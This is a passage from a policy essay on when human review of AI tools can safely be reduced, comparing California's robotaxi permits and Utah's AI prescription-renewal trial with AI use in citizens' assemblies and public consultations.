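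The DMV can suspend a permit if the cars pose an unreasonable risk or if the company misrepresents their safety. In October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, three weeks after one of the company's robotaxis struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Another car had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it went back to an earlier stage. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which suggests how much a regulator depends on what a company shows it.

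Failures in public deliberation are harder to notice than robotaxi crashes. When a robotaxi hits someone, witnesses see it, the police arrive, and the company has to file a report. If an AI tool loses 200 residents' comments, the resulting report still reads well, and each of those residents may assume that the council disagreed with them. Changes in safety are also fairly easy to measure for robotaxis because they make thousands of similar trips a week, whereas a city might hold one assembly a year, each on a different subject.

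California's model is still useful because it separates permission to test a system from permission to use it on the public, and because a system can be returned to the testing stage.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's AI programme rests on a 2024 law. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the law lets the state's AI office and its licensing division agree not to enforce certain rules against a company during a trial. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, officials and then outside experts review the company's proposal, which the company may have to revise. The company then gives officials a demonstration or a version of the product to test and try to break.

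The best-known trial began in January 2026. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, at $4 each. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages:

1. Doctors approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out.
2. They review the next 1,000 afterwards.
3. The system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

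Other accounts of the agreement differ. Healthesystems gives a total of 250 patients, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. These versions would lead to very different amounts of checking, and patients can't easily tell which is correct.

In August the trial was still in its first stage, and doctors had agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The company also reports 97% agreement, which counts the AI as right if either of two doctors approved. The second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second opinion could only raise the score. Both doctors were also judging a recommendation that the AI had already made. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in data obtained by journalists in October, both doctors disagreed with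 the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns.

By these accounts, the trial moves to its next stage after a set number of cases, and reaching that number is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 250 reviews without a dangerous renewal would rule out only rates above 1.2%. If one renewal in 100 were dangerous, there would still be an 8% chance that the first 250 included none. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals, because doctors had found 31% of its referrals to them too cautious. After such a change, later patients would be using a different system from the one the doctors had checked.

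The office can require changes to the trial if it sees risks. In spring 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused but later dropped two drugs from the list. The newer trials are better designed. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two of them need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. In a third, for acne treatments, a doctor checks prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% monthly. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators.

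Medicine gives slower and less certain feedback than driving. A patient on the wrong dose may still feel ill, have a bad blood test or go to hospital, and a doctor can check the file to see whether a blood test was overdue. When a report on a public deliberation leaves out some residents' views, there is no comparable sign, and analysts who reread the comments may reasonably disagree about the themes. Organisers therefore need to check for such failures, using blind samples and participant review, before anyone withdraws the reviewers.

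### Conditions for reducing review

Whether oversight can safely be reduced depends on how much authority the AI has. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking and aviation. They propose that a mismatch between an AI's authority and the arrangements around it creates either danger or pointless friction. They have not yet tested this idea, but it fits deliberation, where the same model may only sort comments in one project and write the conclusions in another.

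A city could reasonably reduce its review of a task if seven conditions held:

- **Reversible task.** The city keeps the original material and can redo the work before anyone acts on it.
- **Low stakes.** A single mistake can't change the decision or silence a group.
- **Known human baseline.** The city knows how well its own staff do the task without the AI.
- **Participant review.** The people whose words the AI processed can still see and correct the result.
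- **Random audits.** Analysts check a random sample without seeing the AI's answers.
- **Named official.** One person answers for the reduced review and has the power to end it.
- **Automatic return.** Full review resumes when a set limit is passed, without anyone having to argue for it.

People can easily misjudge whether a task is low-stakes. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a prescription renewal looks like paperwork but often requires a judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed. Sorting public comments can also require judgement, for example about whether a letter about a hospital bus belongs under "community impact".

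The automatic return to full review matters most, because the officials who would otherwise have to restore the review are usually those who saved money by cutting it. Suppose that 5% of a tool's labels are clear errors, which two analysts working blind both reject. The city checks 200 labels in each consultation and returns to full review if it finds 17 or more clear errors. If the error rate is still 5%, the check raises a false alarm about one time in 40. If the rate has doubled to 10%, a single check catches the increase about 79% of the time. A new version of the model should also trigger a return, since the transport department found that its tool's results were sensitive to small changes in the instructions and had to retest the tool after each upgrade.

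A city can set up audits, a named official and an automatic return for almost any task. The other four conditions depend on the task.

| | Translating comments | Sorting comments | Facilitating | Drafting final recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the city redo it? | Yes, from the originals | Yes, until officials act on the report | No | Until the final vote |
| Are the stakes low? | Usually, for a single comment | For a label, but not for the list of themes | No | No |
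| Is there a human baseline? | Yes, professional translators | Yes, if analysts work blind | Hardly any | Only against trained amateurs |
| Can participants check it? | Only with help | Yes, their own comment | They may not notice a problem | Yes, if they have time |
| What could the city reduce? | Full checks in well-tested languages | Checks on every label | Staff per table, for simple tools | Officials' editing, but not members' review |

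For translation, the city could check only a sample in each language for which it has good test results, but it should keep full checks for languages in which machine translation is unreliable. A resident who writes in Polish may not be able to judge the English version, which makes participant review difficult. The software could translate the English back into Polish, but the second translation might hide a mistake in the first. A bilingual volunteer would be a better check.

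Comment sorting comes closest to meeting all seven conditions. The city could stop reviewing every label as long as analysts still read some raw comments before approving the themes, and also label a blind sample. Under the Utah draft, this would not be meaningful review of each comment, so the city shouldn't call it that.

Oversight of facilitation tools should depend on how much they influence what people say. Software that only manages the speaking queue has little influence, and in trials in Finland and Nepal it led to changes of opinion similar to those seen with human moderators. One trained person could watch several tables that use it. An AI that summarises the discussion or suggests arguments has far more influence, so each table that uses one should have a person who can overrule it. If the city can't afford a person for each table, it should choose the simpler tool.

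The city should never reduce the panel's own review of its final recommendations. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the agreed statement. They think the second kind risks taking over from the participants. Panel members could let AI find agreement with little supervision, but they need to discuss and vote on every recommendation themselves.

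### Who decides

The agency that runs a consultation knows the most about the work and can change course fastest, but it also keeps any savings from reducing oversight. The transport department developed its tool, evaluated it and then decided that staff could skip one of the checks. It published its reasons, and its earlier research found that the public were generally comfortable with AI analysing responses while people wrote the conclusions. But its evaluation also cites a 2024 survey in which only 30% of people said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. So even if an agency makes a good decision about oversight, it is poorly placed to convince the public of that.

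A regulator could set the same rules for every agency and suspend a tool that failed, as the DMV did with Cruise. No such regulator exists for deliberation, and one would need relevant expertise as well as independence. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw Utah's prescription trial. The head of the medical licensing board said its members learned of the trial from the news. For the acne trial, the licensing board met the company beforehand and chose the doctor who oversees the reviews. A regulator of deliberation would similarly need to include facilitators, translators and people who have taken part in assemblies.

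Regulators can also overrule the people most affected. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let robotaxi companies expand their paid service in San Francisco over the objections of city officials.

A legislature has the best claim to set minimum standards because it is elected, debates in public, and can bind an agency that would like to save money. It would be a poor judge of whether 16 errors in 200 are acceptable. In Utah, lawmakers let officials waive the rules in 2024, but the draft law defining meaningful review is for the 2027 session, a year after the first trial began. A law on consultations could instead require agencies from the start to publish what they check, keep the original comments and name the responsible official, while leaving numerical limits to a regulator. Legislators also have an interest in how consultations turn out, so the rules should apply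 to consultations on their own proposals too.

An assembly could decide for itself, which seems the most democratic option. Suppose the bus panel is running late on its last Saturday. Two checks on the residents' comments won't be finished until Monday. Bilingual staff are comparing some translations with the originals, and an analyst is checking a blind sample of the sorted comments. The panel votes 31 to 9 to skip both checks and finish on Sunday.

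There are some reasons to accept the vote. The organisers chose the members by lot to represent the city, and the checks were meant to serve their discussion. Parliaments also set their own procedures, even though their laws bind everyone else.

But the checks mainly protect the 10,000 people who sent comments, and they had no vote. If 2% of residents share the concern about the hospital, there is a 45% chance that nobody on a panel of 40 does. Members of parliament can lose their seats for cutting corners, but the panel's members finish their work on Sunday and face no similar penalty. The panel is giving up other people's protection, like a patient agreeing that a doctor needn't check someone else's prescription.

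The panel could reasonably drop checks that affect only its members, such as a staff review of the notes each table makes for its own use. But a member who objects should be able to keep the check for their own table. For checks that protect people outside the room, the council should publicly set a minimum that the panel can add to but not reduce, and do so before the process starts. Under that rule, Saturday's vote would have no effect, and the panel would have to wait until Monday or tell the council it had run out of time.

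By the same rule, the panel shouldn't be free to approve the AI's final draft without reading it line by line. Although members would be skipping only their own reading, passengers who lose a bus because of recommendation 23 have as much at stake as the residents whose comments went missing. If an AI facilitator is running the session, a person should take over for any vote on how closely people supervise the AI.
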